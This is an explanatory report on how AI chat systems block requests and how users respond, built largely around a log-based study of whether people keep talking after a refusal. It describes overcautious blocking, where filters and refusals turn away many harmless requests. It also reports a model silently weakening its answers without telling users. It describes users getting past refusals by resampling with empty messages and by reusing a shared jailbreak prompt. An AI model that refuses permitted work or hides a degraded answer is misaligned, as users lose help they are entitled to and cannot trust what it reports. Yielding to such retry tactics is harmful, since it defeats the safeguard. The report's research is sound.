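# What users do after an AI system blocks them, and how block messages shape it

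## The ways an AI system blocks a request

AI systems such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude answer most requests but block some. A block occurs whenever the system withholds some or all of what a user asked for. Each system is built around a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write replies. The system's maker adds other software that can intervene before a reply reaches the user. Companies mostly block requests that could help someone build a weapon, break into a computer network or commit another crime. Some blocks have commercial motives. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for software developers, also lists requests that could help with building competing AI models. A model may also decline because it lacks the information for a correct answer.

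### The forms a block takes

The six main forms of block are a refusal, a stop by a filter, a fallback, a suspended account, partial compliance and a hidden weakening of the answer. The first four normally come with a block message, meaning the text or notice that tells the user a block has happened, while the last two come without one.

A refusal is both the block and the block message, because the model writes it as an ordinary reply. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from o3, an OpenAI model. When asked how to light a pyrogen, a material common in fireworks, from a distance, with figures for the firing circuit, o3 replied only, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." It supplied the same figures when the request was worded as a dry engineering problem. o3 had learned in training to react to apparent intent, and the engineering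 version gave no hint of malice. Other refusals include a reason. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the reasons into lack of ability, company policy and ethics, and calls a refusal without any reason "bare".

A filter is a separate program, usually a smaller AI classifier, that checks requests or answers and can stop them. When one of OpenAI's filters withholds a reply, the user may see "This content can't be shown". OpenAI tells users that this notice does not by itself mean the company has found a violation of its rules. Anthropic's filters check everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so a document someone else wrote can trigger one. A filter can also stop an answer partway through.

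Many people reach these models through an app that another company built. When Anthropic's system blocks a request, it sends the app a stop code, usually with the policy area (such as "cyber") and a short explanation. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* advises developers to write their own message for the user, so the message a blocked person reads may come from the app's developer rather than from the model or Anthropic. If the developer has not prepared a message, the person may see only an empty reply.

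Filters and refusals work independently of each other. OpenAI removes the filters on its GPT-5.6 Sol model for people in one tier of its security access programme. The model still refuses some of their requests, such as requests to attack a live system to test it for weaknesses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*.

In a fallback, the system passes the blocked request to a less capable model to answer. For example, if the filter on Anthropic's Opus 5.5 classifies a virology question as dual-use, meaning that the answer could serve medicine or a weapon, the older Opus 5 answers it. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, users see a notice about the switch and a label naming the model that wrote the answer. If they turn off automatic switching, the conversation pauses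 at a block, and they can either edit the message or send it to a weaker model themselves. Claude Fable 5, a more powerful Anthropic model from June 2026, works similarly.

Partial compliance is a reply that gives general information and leaves out the usable detail without saying that it is declining. Under the OpenAI policy that Yuan and colleagues describe, a question about the most effective methods of car thieves may get a broad overview of well-known methods without further detail. A user who wanted only an overview may never notice that anything was left out. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how people perceive different replies, calls this effect the "illusion of compliance". OpenAI's GPT-5, which the company trained under this policy, is sometimes more open about what it leaves out. Its reply to the engineering version of the fireworks question counts as a refusal, despite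 the help it gave, because it began by declining to give detailed instructions. It then discussed safety standards and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers.

When a system weakens an answer without telling the user, the block is harder to spot because the answer looks like the model's best attempt. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 degraded its answers to prompts about building cutting-edge AI. Within days of Fable 5's launch, Anthropic promised to tell users when their requests were rejected or downgraded (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

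Suspending an account blocks all its later requests, whatever they contain. Anthropic (2025) counted 690,000 accounts banned in the first half of 2025, and their owners can ask for a review. If OpenAI's systems flag a run of an account's requests as risky, the company can take the milder step of adding checks, which delay everything the account sends to certain models, including requests on unrelated subjects. The checks end once the account's recent activity no longer meets OpenAI's criteria.

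### Why many blocked users are legitimate

A false positive is a legitimate request that the system blocks by mistake. Soon after Fable 5 came out, Mike Famulare, a research scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, filed a bug report. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* reports that a filter was sending nearly every session on his account to a weaker model from the first message, including one in which he had typed only "hello!"

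Many false positives follow from a deliberate choice about where to set the filter. A classifier typically scores each request for how harmful it looks, and its developer picks the threshold above which the filter triggers. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic writes that it sets its filters to "trigger on a set of requests that we know are likely benign". It calls this set the safety margin, and it means that a request has to look very clearly safe to get past the filter. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier release, knowing this would frustrate users.

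In a companion post, Anthropic lists the cybersecurity work that the margin affects. It classes scanning publicly accessible systems, or looking for weaknesses that other tools can already find, as low-risk, but the filters still block a large fraction of these requests. It classes debugging, log analysis, installing patches and studying for a security certificate as benign, and acknowledges that any blocks there are likely to be false positives. Such blocks are mistakes about the individual request, even though Anthropic expected them when it chose the setting.

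The main argument for a margin is that the filter then misses few harmful requests. A margin also limits what a jailbreak attempt can achieve. A jailbreak attempt is a message written to make a model produce what its maker has set it to withhold. Many such attempts shift the line between blocked and allowed requests only slightly. If the margin is wide, an attacker who gets just past its edge gets answers only to harmless requests and gains little.

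Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because waiting for a finer filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months. An update in August 2026 cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could also see roughly 60% fewer interventions on cybersecurity. Updates can also increase blocking. After Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's filters in June, Anthropic trained a new filter that stops their method in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding work.

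Even without any margin, a filter can stop far more harmless requests than harmful ones if harmful requests are very rare. Suppose users send 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and the filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly stops 0.5% of the rest. It would then stop 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones.

- Harmful requests blocked: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- Harmless requests blocked: 999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000
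- Harmful share of all blocks: 95 ÷ 5,095 ≈ 1.9%

The filter wrongly blocks only one in 200 harmless requests, but more than 98% of its block messages go to people whose request was harmless.

Catching more of the harmful requests would barely raise their share of the blocks. A filter that caught all 100 would raise it to 2.0%. Reducing wrongful blocks would have a much larger effect. If the filter stopped 0.05% of harmless requests instead of 0.5%, it would block about 500 of them, and the harmful share would rise to 16%. The conclusion depends on harmful requests being rare, though. If one request in 100 were harmful, about two blocks in three would be correct, and a service that attracts many attackers might be closer to that case.

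The invented filter blocks about 0.5% of all requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested an Anthropic filter against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons on the company's live traffic. It flagged 0.05% of requests, down from 0.38% for an earlier version. Both figures include harmful and harmless requests, so neither is a false-positive rate. At 0.05%, a million requests would produce 500 blocks, and if only 100 of the million were harmful, at least four in five blocks would be mistakes. Anthropic says that Fable 5, with its wide margin, launched with safeguards that triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many requests, so that figure isn't directly comparable with the others. Unless harmful requests are much more common than 100 in a million, most people who see a block message meant no harm.

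### What a user can do next

A blocked user may accept the answer and carry on with whatever the system did offer. They may retry, by resending or rephrasing the request, or attempt a jailbreak. They may give up on the task, or switch, taking the request to another model or service. They may also appeal, which here covers everything from reporting a mistake to applying for verified access, a programme that loosens blocks for users after the company has checked their identity and purpose. One person may do several of these. For example, a security tester might reword a request twice, read the weaker model's answer, find it useless and open a rival's chatbot while an application for verified access is pending.

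Companies recommend some of these steps. OpenAI suggests that people with a permitted request narrow its scope, leave out exploit details they do not need, and try again. It adds that rewording a request does not change whether it is allowed. Anthropic suggests editing the blocked message before retrying, because the original text can trigger the filter again while it stays in the conversation.

Retries are hard to interpret because an honest clarification and a jailbreak attempt can both ask for the same thing in different words. In the fireworks example with o3, a hobbyist explaining the task better and someone hiding a motive could have written the same engineering version of the question.

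Users who see no block message are unlikely to consider some of the options. A user who does not know that the system weakened an answer has no reason to appeal, and may conclude that the model is bad at the subject.

### Kinds of evidence

Most studies of block messages ask people to rate them. In one such experiment, reported in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 participants each judged 18 interactions with an AI system. The replies included correct answers, fabricated answers and, in most conditions, refusals in which the system said it lacked the knowledge to answer. Participants were most satisfied with the correct answers and least satisfied with the refusals, even though they recognised that the fabricated answers were less accurate. Because researchers control what each participant sees, rating studies can isolate the effect of a single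 feature, such as an added explanation. But the researchers also supplied the questions, and participants who rated a refusal poorly did not have to decide whether to rephrase, leave or try a competitor.

On the website Chatbot Arena, people compare two models' replies and pick the better one. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, cites an analysis by Pasch of about 50,000 such votes, in which ethical refusals won 8% of their comparisons, against 36% for ordinary replies. These votes measure which reply people prefer when they can see both. Most blocked users have no second reply to choose, and the votes don't measure what those users do next.

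Conversation logs record what users do after a refusal. Kireyev uses two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, to measure re-engagement, meaning whether the user sends another message in the same conversation. Language models pick their words partly at random, so the same model will sometimes refuse a prompt and sometimes answer a nearly identical one. Comparing users who were refused with users who were answered in such cases gives an estimate of the effect of the refusal itself. But the log ends with the conversation, so researchers cannot tell from it whether a user who stopped writing accepted the refusal, gave up or switched to another service.

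Interviews can fill that gap, since people can describe what they did on several services and why. But interviews usually involve few people, who may misremember or be reluctant to admit to a jailbreak attempt.

Documented incidents, such as bug reports and news stories, prove that something has happened at least once. They often preserve details that researchers would not have thought to include in an experiment, such as Famulare's "hello!" But they are a poor guide to how often something happens. The news report of his complaint cites an estimate of 18 to 30 million users, and among that many people even a very low error rate produces many angry posts.

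## Whether people keep talking after a refusal

Kireyev used conversation logs to estimate how many people leave a conversation because of a refusal. The study could measure the effect precisely for 13 combinations of model and user group. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the share of users who sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. It had no clear effect in the other six. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, and there seems to be no comparable estimate for newer ones.

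### Treating chance refusals as an experiment

The most direct way to measure how a refusal affects whether people keep talking would be to refuse a random half of requests and answer the rest. Companies routinely run such experiments, called A/B tests, on other features, but this one would require them to answer risky requests on purpose. Developers who build apps on another company's model can't run it, because they don't control when the model refuses.

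Kireyev's method relies on refusals that happened partly by chance. In the logs, ten conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo open with the same request, word for word, for an episode of an *Encanto* series in which one character hypnotises her cousin into acting like a dog. The model refused nine times and, by chance, answered once.

The method has five steps:

1. Take the user's first message, the model's first reply, and whether the user then sent anything more. Even an empty message counts.
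2. Have another AI model label each first reply as a refusal or not.
3. Keep only prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool scores above 0.01 for risk. Harmless prompts score almost zero, and most refusals occur above that line.
4. Turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
5. Compare users who got a refusal with users who got an answer to a similar prompt with a similar risk score.

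The quantity that Kireyev estimates is

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1].

T is 1 if the model refused and 0 if it did not. Y(1) is 1 if the user would send another message after a refusal and 0 if not, and Y(0) is the same for an answer. E is the average, and the condition after the bar limits it to conversations in which the model refused. The whole expression is the share of refused users who sent another message, minus the share of those same users who would have sent one if the model had answered. A value of −10 points means that for every 100 refusals, ten fewer people sent another message than would have after an answer.

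For each conversation, the log records what the user did after a refusal or after an answer, but never both. The method therefore has to use other users' behavior to estimate what a refused user would have done after an answer.

### Why the raw gap misleads

The obvious estimate compares everyone who got a refusal with everyone who got an answer. This can be badly wrong, because the two groups asked for different things. Suppose a log holds 400 risky prompts and 600 mild ones, with these invented results:

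| Prompts | Refused | Carried on after a refusal | Answered | Carried on after an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 200 | 56 (28%) | 200 | 60 (30%) |
| Mild | 60 | 33 (55%) | 540 | 324 (60%) |
| All | 260 | 89 (34.2%) | 740 | 384 (51.9%) |

People kept talking after 34.2% of refusals and 51.9% of answers, a raw gap of about 18 points. But a refusal lowers the rate by only 2 points among risky prompts and 5 points among mild ones. The raw gap is larger because people who send risky prompts tend to leave whether or not they are refused, and risky prompts make up 77% of the refused group but only 27% of the answered group.

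Among users who got an answer, 30% kept talking after a risky prompt and 60% after a mild one. At those rates, if the model had answered all 260 refused users, about 60 of the 200 who sent risky prompts and 36 of the 60 who sent mild ones would have kept talking, or 96 in total. The actual number was 89, so the refusals reduced the number who kept talking by seven, or 2.7 percentage points. The other 15 points of the raw gap come from the mix of prompts.

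The same thing happened with Koala-13b, an early chatbot model whose conversations date from 2023. Its raw gap of −21 points shrank to −3 after adjustment. The correction was much smaller for the older GPT-4 models. In one GPT-4o-mini sample, the raw gap was +2 points, which would suggest that refusals kept people talking. The adjusted estimate was −5, but it is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

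### Matching and the doubly robust estimator

Matching, the simpler of the two ways to adjust, pairs refused prompts with nearly identical answered ones and compares what the two users in each pair did. But most prompts have no close match. For Vicuna-13b, another early chatbot model, 537 refusals produced only 61 close pairs.

Kireyev's main estimates therefore use every conversation and two statistical models. One model predicts, from the prompt, the chance m that a user keeps talking after an answer. The other predicts the chance e that the chatbot refuses. In the invented example, m is 30% and e is 50% for risky prompts, while m is 60% and e is 10% for mild ones.

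Either prediction would be enough by itself if it were accurate. The first gives the 96 users calculated above. The second can be used to reweight the answered group so that it has the same mix of prompts as the refused group. Each answered conversation gets the weight e/(1 − e), which is 1 for a risky prompt and 1/9 for a mild one. The 540 mild conversations then count as 60, and the 200 risky ones still count as 200. The number of users who carried on becomes 60 with risky prompts plus 324/9 = 36 with mild ones, which is again 96.

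The doubly robust estimator combines the two, so that one can be wrong without spoiling the result:

effect = [sum over refused users of (Y − m) − sum over answered users of (Y − m) × e/(1 − e)] ÷ number of refused users.

Here Y is 1 if the user kept talking and 0 if not. The first sum measures how far refused users fell short of the prediction. The second measures how wrong the same prediction was for comparable users who got an answer, and subtracting it removes that error.

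Suppose the first model, m, wrongly predicts 50% for everybody. Its prediction for the 260 refused users is that 130 carry on, so the first sum is 89 − 130 = −41. Among answered users, the weighted error is (60 − 100) + (324 − 270)/9 = −34. The difference is −7, and −7/260 is the same −2.7 points as before. If instead m is right and e is wrong, the errors in the second sum average out to zero and the answer is again −2.7. With real data, having one correct model protects the estimate only approximately, and the protection fails if both models are wrong.

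Kireyev's method section gives the version of this formula that averages over all prompts. This report gives the version for refused users, which the study's worked example uses to reproduce one of the published results.

### What the estimates show

The study covers 15 models. Four appear in two groups of users, which makes 19 combinations of model and user group, and 13 of these had enough data for a precise estimate. The LMSYS-Chat-1M log comes from a demonstration website where visitors chose a model between April and August 2023. WildChat comes from a website that offered OpenAI's models for free, and the study uses its conversations from 2023 to 2025. Kireyev took some WildChat samples from general traffic and others only from prompts above the risk cut-off.

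The table shows the change in the share of refused users who sent another message. An effect is statistically significant if its interval excludes zero.

| Model | Sample | Change (points) | 95% interval | Expected to carry on if answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | WildChat, risky | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 | 34% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (November 2023) | WildChat, risky | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 | 28% |
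| Vicuna-33b | LMSYS | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 | 30% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (January 2024) | WildChat, risky | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 | 31% |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, general | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 | 18% |
| Vicuna-13b | LMSYS | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 | 30% |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, risky | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, risky | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 | 15% |
| Koala-13b | LMSYS | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 | 11% |
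| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, general | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 | 3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | WildChat, risky | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 | 2% |
| Llama-13b | LMSYS | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 | 7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | WildChat, risky | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 | 25% |

Kireyev does not list the last column, but readers can calculate it to within about a point from the study's analysis of labelling errors. The column matters because a fall of a few points is large if few people would have continued without a refusal. With the first GPT-4, refusals stopped about half of the users who would otherwise have sent another message (17 points out of 34). With GPT-4o, they stopped 42% of such users in general traffic and 29% in the risky sample.

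The column also changes how to read some of the results that look like no effect. If GPT-4.1-mini had answered the prompts it refused, only about 2% of those users would have carried on, so a refusal could not have lowered that share by more than about 2 points. The estimate is near zero because almost everyone in that sample sent one message and left, and it doesn't show that people have become more tolerant of refusals.

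Across the three GPT-4 versions, the estimated loss falls from 17.4 to 13.4 to 9.8 points. The difference between the first and last versions is 7.6 points, give or take about 12, so it could easily be chance. Each version also had different users and months of traffic, so the decline doesn't establish that OpenAI got better at refusing or that users got used to refusals. As a share of the users who would have carried on, the loss barely changed between the first two versions (51% and 49%) and then fell to 32%.

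GPT-4o lost 7.6 points in one group of users and 2.9 in the other, although the website, the model version and most of the months were the same. Kireyev concludes that the loss from a refusal depends partly on who is asking. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin, because the difference of 4.7 points has a margin of error of about 5. The difference is still a reason not to rank models by comparing estimates from different samples.

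GPT-3.5-turbo is the exception, as its refusals appear to be followed by more messages. Kireyev attributes this to users who kept asking for the refused content. When the analysis compares only prompts from different people, the estimate drops from +8.2 to +1.9 points, and neither figure is distinguishable from zero.

Even if each refusal has a sizeable effect on whether people keep talking, the overall loss can be small. GPT-4o refused 540 of the risky prompts in its general-traffic sample. A drop of 7.6 percentage points in the share of those conversations that continued means about 41 ended early, out of 14,848 in the sample. This count excludes refusals of prompts below the risk cut-off.

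A company that watched only for complaints could miss these departures, because people who leave silently write no feedback. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined the feedback users wrote in the same two logs and found that refusals were about equally common among replies that drew negative feedback, replies that drew positive feedback and replies picked at random.

### How far the estimates can be trusted

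The findings depend on the assumption that when two prompts have similar embeddings and risk scores, only chance determines which one the model refuses. This assumption would fail if the model responded to something the embedding misses, such as phrasing typical of jailbreak attempts, and if people who write that way also tend to stay or leave regardless of whether the model refuses.

Most refusals were fairly predictable. Given a random pair of one refused and one answered prompt from the November 2023 GPT-4-Turbo sample, Kireyev's prediction correctly identifies the refused one 90% of the time. The useful chance variation therefore comes from borderline prompts. When Kireyev dropped every prompt with a predicted refusal chance below 10% or above 90%, no estimate changed by more than about 3 points. That is reassuring about the statistical models, but it can't rule out a hidden difference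 between the remaining prompts.

Kireyev also calculated how strong a hidden difference between two closely matched prompts would have to be to explain each result away. For the first GPT-4, it would have to multiply the odds of a refusal by more than six. The November 2023 GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o in general traffic also pass the study's threshold of three for a strong result. Vicuna-33b passes only when the matching uses the risk score alone, a looser method that tends to exaggerate losses. The other three significant losses don't reach the threshold with either matching method, so they are easier to doubt.

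The method works worst on the models that refuse most often. Llama-2-13b-chat, a Meta model, refused 68% of its risky prompts, often so predictably that few answers were available for comparison. Its estimated loss was 24.5 points, with an interval 23 points wide, and Kireyev left it out of the main results. The study may therefore miss some of the largest effects.

Labelling is another possible source of error. Kireyev's labels come mainly from one AI model, and a second model, WildGuard, matched its labels on 89% of first replies. Replies that decline one part of a request and help with another are among the hardest to label. If the labelling mistakes are unrelated to whether people carry on, they only pull the estimates towards zero, but a partly helpful reply probably does affect whether someone carries on.

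When Kireyev reran the analysis with WildGuard's labels alone, the three GPT-4 losses shrank to 13.8, 11.8 and 6.8 points but remained clear. Vicuna-13b's loss fell from 7.1 to 1.8 points and was no longer significant. Llama-13b, which had no safety training, had shown no effect but now showed a small, significant loss. Kireyev had suggested that the original lack of effect for Llama-13b might mean that people leave only after refusals from safety-trained models, but this is weak support because the result changes with the labeller.

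The users were not typical either. Both websites attracted enthusiasts and people testing what the models would say. In one logged prompt, a user asks the model to "say something bad" to use when cursing at neighbours. Someone trying out a model has little at stake and may continue after a refusal that would stop a person with a deadline. The study also covers only English conversations, and its risk cut-off removes plainly harmless prompts that a model refused by mistake, so its estimates may not apply to people who meet such refusals. Kireyev advises companies to measure the effect on their own users. Labelling the conversations costs about $0.30 per 1,000.

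This outcome measures only whether people keep talking. Someone who accepts the refusal and stops counts as lost, as does someone who leaves in anger, while someone who stays to argue counts as retained. Most messages after a refusal pressed for the same thing again.

Some people counted as leaving after a refusal may have opened a new chat and tried again. In about four in five matched pairs in the three largest WildChat samples, both conversations came from the same internet address, which usually means the same person sent nearly the same prompt twice. Comparing only conversations from different people does not solve this, since any of them could also have opened a new chat.

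### Evidence on newer models

The newest model in the study is GPT-4.1-mini, with conversations from April to July 2025. OpenAI later shifted towards partial compliance with GPT-5, which could lead fewer people to leave or could just make their reasons for leaving harder to see.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tested three newer open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 100,000 WildChat prompts and found that they refused between 2.3% and 4.3% of them. WildChat's publishers had already removed toxic prompts, so the rate on unfiltered traffic could be higher. No users saw the replies, so the test doesn't show how people would have reacted.

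The rating experiment by Nahar and colleagues used replies from newer models, GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it did not measure whether people would have left the conversation.

Meta has come closest to testing on a live service whether people keep talking after a refusal. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Between the first version and the last, wrongful refusals in a sample of user traffic fell from over 20% to under 5%. After the public launch in July 2024, Meta compared each new version with the previous one in seven-day A/B tests on randomly chosen users, and seven of the eight new versions increased use.

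Fewer refusals may have helped, but the tests can't isolate their effect because each version changed many things at once. These included tone, how well the characters followed instructions, and the ability to make images, which raised one measure of use by 1.7% when Meta first added it. Meta also recorded whether users kept talking within ten minutes of a reply, so it has the data for an analysis like Kireyev's, but Nie and colleagues don't report one.

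### Leaving for longer than one conversation

The best log evidence on whether a bad reply drives people away for good comes from an older kind of chatbot, one that matched customers' messages to a fixed set of banking topics. Li, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *A Conversation Analysis of Non-Progress and Coping Strategies*, studied 1,685 people who used a Taiwanese bank's chatbot on Facebook Messenger in mid-2017. The chatbot failed in 9.4% of exchanges, either by misunderstanding what the customer wanted or by saying it was unsure what they meant and asking them to rephrase.

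The researchers counted a customer as having abandoned the chatbot if they stayed away for more than ten days. This cut-off is reasonable because about 80% of the people who came back did so within ten days, and few of those who stayed away longer returned before the log ended.

Of all abandonments, 45% came after a single failure and 90% after no more than three in a row. Kireyev cites these figures as a sign of the harm refusals might do. But only 14.9% of customers left at their first failure, and 25.9% of those who met a second in a row left then. Single failures account for so many abandonments largely because far more people meet one failure than several.

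Even the 14.9% may overstate the effect of the failure. The average customer had only 1.7 sessions with the chatbot, and someone who wanted an exchange rate might have no reason to come back soon even after a perfect answer. Li and colleagues don't report how many customers stayed away after a successful exchange. Without that comparison, we can't tell from the log how many left because of the failure. The raw gap in Kireyev's data has the same problem.

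Most customers kept talking to the chatbot after it failed. In 35% of cases they tried the same subject again, usually in different words, and in about 41% they changed the subject, at least for a while. In another 7% they left and returned within ten days, and in about 18% they abandoned the chatbot. Customers could also use the bank's website, app or branches, which probably made leaving easier.

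These failures were misunderstandings, so customers had good reason to think that better wording would fix them. A refusal on policy grounds gives less reason to try again. The closest parallel to such a refusal is the chatbot's reply that it did not understand. When customers added an explanation to an earlier message and got that reply, more than half abandoned the chatbot. When it misread the explanation and continued anyway, about half as many did. But the first group contains only around 40 cases, and the pattern was reversed for customers trying to restart a conversation.

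People asked about their intentions sound less forgiving than the bank's customers were. Gartner (2026), a consultancy, surveyed 3,566 customers in early 2026 and found that only 27% would be willing to try a customer service chatbot again after a negative experience. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a "negative experience" can be much worse than one misunderstood message. Still, the bank's log is a reason to doubt that nearly three-quarters of customers would stay away.

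## Retrying, rephrasing and trying to defeat the block

When people in the chat logs sent another message after a refusal, most of them asked for the same thing again. Kireyev had GPT-5.4-mini sort these messages into six categories, using all 3,046 from the 13 combinations of model and user group that had precise estimates. For comparison, GPT-5.4-mini also sorted 2,000 messages that people sent after getting an answer. The table leaves out messages with no text.

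| What the message did | After a refusal | After an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Retried or rephrased the request | 58.3% | 82.8% |
| Used jailbreak-style tactics | 19.5% | 6.5% |
| Moved to a new topic | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| Complained without retrying | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Gave thanks, said goodbye or made small talk | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| Other | 1.5% | 0.8% |

The first row compares different behaviors. Its category includes anyone who refined their request after getting an answer, for instance by asking for a shorter version, whereas after a refusal it means asking again for something the model had withheld.

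Jailbreak-style tactics, which include manipulation, threats and role-play meant to free the model from its rules, were three times as common after a refusal. That doesn't show that refusals provoke them, because this comparison, unlike Kireyev's estimates of how many people leave, doesn't adjust for what people originally asked. Some refused users had opened with a jailbreak attempt and might have continued in the same style even after an answer. Complaints were eight times as common after a refusal, and refusals are a more obvious cause of those.

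These percentages cover only users who continued the conversation after a refusal. The study's counts add up to about 22,200 refusals across the 13 samples, and users sent another message after 14% of them. About 7% of refusals therefore led to a retry with text in the same conversation, and 2.3% led to jailbreak-style tactics. The true rates are higher, because many people retried in a new conversation.

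### The group that kept pressing send

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model whose refusals seemed to keep people talking. After a refusal, 78% of its users' messages containing text were retries or escalations. The share was the same across the whole study, so it doesn't explain why GPT-3.5-turbo users looked different.

Users in this group treated refusals as a matter of chance and tried again, often by sending an empty message, which makes the model write another reply. After a refusal, 41% of their messages contained no text, compared with at most 5.5% in any other group. After an answer, only 1.3% of their messages were empty. When Kireyev spot-checked these conversations, the reply after an empty message often contained what the model had just refused to write.

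The empty messages can account for the whole apparent rise. About 33% of refused users sent another message, compared with about 25% who would have done so after an answer. Excluding empty messages lowers the 33% to about 19% but hardly changes the 25%. By that count, refusals reduced the share of people who typed something by roughly 5 points. This is rough because the original estimate has a margin of error of 14 points and some people who sent an empty message would otherwise have typed something.

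Short refusals seem to have encouraged the habit. The apparent rise came entirely from the shorter half of this group's refusals (about 62 characters or less), where it was 14 points, compared with roughly zero for the longer half. Neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero, though.

Many of the retries came from returning users. Of the 739 pairs of similar prompts that Kireyev matched in this group, 455 were almost word-for-word identical. In one pair, a user submitted the same widely shared jailbreak prompt in two conversations, left the one where the model refused, and continued the one where it complied. Kireyev writes that such users treat a refusal as an obstacle to get past rather than a signal to stop.

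### Continued use is not satisfaction

A company that measured only engagement would have counted each of those empty messages as a success. Finding out whether people who keep typing are getting what they want requires asking them.

*MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to collect conversations along with users' own verdicts on them. Over two weeks, 25 college students contributed 194 usable ChatGPT conversations, with notes on what they had wanted and how it went. Conversations with at least one follow-up message from the student failed 30.0% of the time, compared with 12.0% for those with a single message. Students sent an average of 6.1 messages in failed conversations and 3.1 in successful ones. One student gave up on a coding problem because it was "too much work to continue troubleshooting".

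Only one of the 45 failures involved a refusal or a limit on what ChatGPT could do, so the result applies to refusals only by analogy. Follow-up messages also aren't always a bad sign, since 70% of the conversations that had them succeeded. Coding problems take more messages than most tasks and fail more often, whatever the quality of the first reply. The students also chose which conversations to submit. The pilot does show that the number of messages is a poor substitute for asking whether users got what they wanted.

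Kireyev concludes that the measured losses are a minimum. If many of the people who stay after a refusal are still trying to get past it, the loss of satisfied use must be at least as large as the loss of use. This holds for people whose retries fail, but some retries work, and a person who gets a good answer on the second attempt may be content.

### When another try pays

Suppose a history teacher asks for an account of a gas attack in the First World War, and the model refuses by mistake. Suppose also that it refuses this request 80% of the time, and that each try is independent, meaning that the result of one tells you nothing about the next. The chance of at least one answer in *n* tries is

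1 − 0.8ⁿ.

If each try has an independent 20% chance of getting past the block, the chance that at least one of five tries succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. For ten tries it is 89%. A retry takes a few seconds, and the sixth try is as likely to succeed as the first, so a user who found the first retry worth the effort has the same reason to try again after five refusals.

Often, however, the tries are not independent. An average refusal rate of 80% can also come from a model that *always* refuses three-quarters of the requests on some subject and refuses the other quarter only one time in five:

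0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.80.

Now someone with a random request from this mix has only a 25% chance of getting an answer in five tries, because the model always refuses three-quarters of the requests. A first refusal makes it much more likely that the request is one of these, so the chance that the next try works falls from 20% to 5%.

Real models behave more like this second case. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open-weight models, 20 times each, while varying how randomly the models picked words. Depending on the model, between 72% and 82% of the prompts got the same decision all 20 times. For the rest, the model switched at least once between refusing, helping partly and complying.

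Replies varied most where the rules are unclear. Of the prompts Larsen classed as copyright-related, 89% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 replies to each prompt agreed. None of the 15 self-harm prompts were unstable. All these prompts came from collections of harmful requests, so the experiment doesn't measure mistaken refusals directly. But a harmless request that a model refuses by mistake is probably borderline too, and retrying is most likely to work on borderline requests.

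A system can also remove chance from retries. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) describes a method that switches some prompts to a mode in which the model always picks the most probable next word. If the result is a refusal, the user gets the same refusal on every try. A filter that scores only the request will also tend to give identical text the same score each time, while one that checks the answer may score each try differently because the answer changes.

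Earlier attempts can also make later ones less likely to succeed, because blocked text left in the conversation may trigger the filter again and repeated flagged requests may lead to extra checks on the account.

A reworded request has new odds of getting through, but it can fail too. In an experiment reported in *Moderator* (2024), participants received $1 for trying to get forbidden pictures out of the image generator SDXL and another $1 if they succeeded. They did not know the moderation policy. All of them quickly succeeded on the original model, but on the moderated versions, 65% had not succeeded after 15 attempts. If each attempt had an independent one-in-five chance of success, only about 4% would have failed that many times. Those who succeeded needed 8.3 times more attempts than on the original model. The $1 bonus was a small incentive, so people who badly wanted a picture might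 have kept trying longer.

### Who pushes against a block, and why

Someone who rewords a request may be correcting a misunderstanding, testing what the model will do, or looking for harmful content. Kireyev's categories can't distinguish these motives because they classify messages by tactic. The wording of a request can also be misleading. One request in the logs, "Write a python code to destroy world", sounds alarming but is almost certainly a joke, while someone with a real plan might use much less dramatic wording.

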